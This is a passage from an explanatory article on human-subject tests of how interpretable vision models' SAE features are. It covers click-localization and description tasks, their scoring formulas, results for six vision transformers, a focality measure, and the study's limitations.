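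The reversal depends on correcting by subtraction, which assumes that elimination and recognition never help on the same trial. Suppose instead that they succeed independently, and that people guess when both fail. People who score 83% then know the answer in 66% of trials, and people who score 60% know it in 20%. Recognition then succeeds in nearly equal shares of trials, 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32. The control shows that raw accuracy isn't enough to rank models a few points apart, but it doesn't show which of these two is easier to understand.

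The automated score has the same weakness, because its formula also depends on similarity to the weak references. In the invented trial, suppose both test photographs have a similarity of 0.4 to the strong references, so those references don't help distinguish them. If their similarities to the weak references are 0.4 and 0.8, the values of d are 0 and −0.4, and p is again 0.88.

### Clicking and describing

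Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants couldn't solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. They tested SAE features instead of neurons, which can be polysemantic. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues had earlier compared neurons with SAE features using human participants, and found that testing neurons can hide differences between models.

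The team chose features by taking 559 photographs, each from a different broad category, and finding the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision on each photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features.

Participants saw a synthetic image for the feature, its nine top images, and a heatmap for each of these showing where the feature responded. The heatmaps came from RISE, a form of occlusion that hides random parts of an image. Participants then did one of two tasks:

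- **Localizability.** They clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond.
- **Semanticity.** They described the feature in a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

The program scores a click against the RISE heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's mean value. The score is

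0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

A click on a pixel of exactly average value scores 0.5, and a click on the highest value scores 1. If the response is concentrated in a small area, the mean may be higher than 80% of the pixel values, so m = 0.8. A click at p = 0.9 then scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.75. If the response is more spread out and m = 0.5, the same p scores 0.9.

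Clicking a random pixel scores 0.75 − m/2 on average, which equals the researchers' stated chance level of 0.5 only when m = 0.5. When m = 0.8, the average is 0.35. Random clicks therefore score lower on concentrated features than on spread-out ones.

The descriptions are scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well the words match crops from the top images, as measured by CLIP. It ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, with 0.19 expected by chance. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are.

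The team recruited about 440 people and analysed 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed its checks. It compared six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B learned from labelled photographs (supervised training). The other four are foundation models, meant for reuse in many tasks, and are the same size as ViT-B. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images without labels, and CLIP and SigLIP from images paired with text. The table gives each model's median scores, except for confidence, which is an average. The researchers multiplied the localizability scores by 100.

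| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B did better than all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. One of the two tasks involves pointing and the other writing, so their broadly similar rankings make it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of either task.

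SAE quality doesn't seem to explain the ranking. ViT-S and ViT-B had almost equally accurate SAEs but differed by nearly 6 points in localizability. The team also trained a second SAE for each model and rescored only the features that appeared in both. Each model's localizability changed by at most 3.3 points.

The choice of features may have favoured the supervised models, though. The team chose features that were important for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, which is close to what supervised models learn to do. Such features may often lie on the main object, where people tend to click anyway. Asking people to click without seeing any explanation would show how much this matters. In the test with covers, people reached 60% without any references.

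### Focal features

The best predictor of a model's scores was how focal its features were, meaning how far their responses were confined to a small part of the image. For a heatmap with n pixels and values x₁ to xₙ, all zero or above, the researchers measured this as

H = (√n − Σxᵢ / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

For four pixels, H is 1 when the values are 1 0 0 0, 0.59 when they are 1 1 0 0 and 0 when they are 1 1 1 1. Across the six models, H had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. A viewer can point at or name something definite in a focal response, but has to guess what the bright areas of a spread-out one have in common. DINOv3, whose training encourages local features, scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 in localizability.

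H doesn't depend on where the active pixels are, so two active pixels in opposite corners score the same as two side by side. A second measure, based on how well a heatmap compresses, was meant to capture how the active pixels are grouped. It correlated significantly only with agreement.

It is also unclear whether a focal response makes an individual feature easier to understand. The 2023 study found no reliable link between how sharply a channel's map peaked and how well people did on that channel. This is consistent with the other finding, which compares averages for six models rather than individual channels. The models also differ in other ways. Those that represented broad similarities between things more as people do also tended to score higher.

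Six models are too few to establish Colin and colleagues' conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. The correlation between localizability and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, which is not statistically significant for six models but is close to the −0.54 found for 835 models using the automated score.

### Confidence without accuracy

People were more confident describing DINOv2's features than any other model's (3.68 out of 5), but DINOv2 ranked last for localizability and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Across the models, confidence correlated only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). A researcher who finds DINOv2's features clear may therefore be naming them wrongly, and a second person may well name them differently.

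In the 2020 experiment, confidence and accuracy both rose when real photographs replaced synthetic images. But participants learned after every trial whether they had been right, and someone browsing a unit's top images gets no such feedback.

### What the scores leave out

The localizability scores depend on heatmaps as the answer key, and a heatmap is only an estimate of where a feature responds. To check this, the team rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC:

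| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE heatmaps | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| HSIC heatmaps | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |

ViT-B still comes first, but its lead over the best foundation model shrinks from 6.3 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP score low is stronger than the evidence that foundation models in general are harder to understand. The plausibility scores have a similar weakness because CLIP, one of the models being compared, is also the judge. But with six other judges, ViT-B still beat all four foundation models, and SigLIP still came last.

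The study also covers only the last layer or so of each model, whereas the 2023 study sampled many layers. The average automated score across 835 models rose through most of the network and then dropped in the last tenth of the layers, so a model's final layer may not represent the rest. Five of the six models are the same size, so the results provide little evidence about whether the gap would persist in larger ones.

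Even a perfect score would show only that people can predict a feature's response, not that they know what the response does in the network. If a channel responds to grass and most of the photographs with grass also show dogs, a person who thinks it detects dogs will often choose the right photograph. A click on the new image would expose this mistake if the dog and the grass were far enough apart. But a person can know exactly where a channel responds without knowing whether any later layer uses its output. Finding that out takes an ablation. The 2026 study chose features by estimating from gradients how important they were to a classifier's decisions, but its participants' answers did not test those estimates.

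Barez and colleagues also list a more practical measure, which is how much an explanation increases the share of a model's errors that people can fix. Someone could score well on every test described here and still be unable to fix any of the model's errors.
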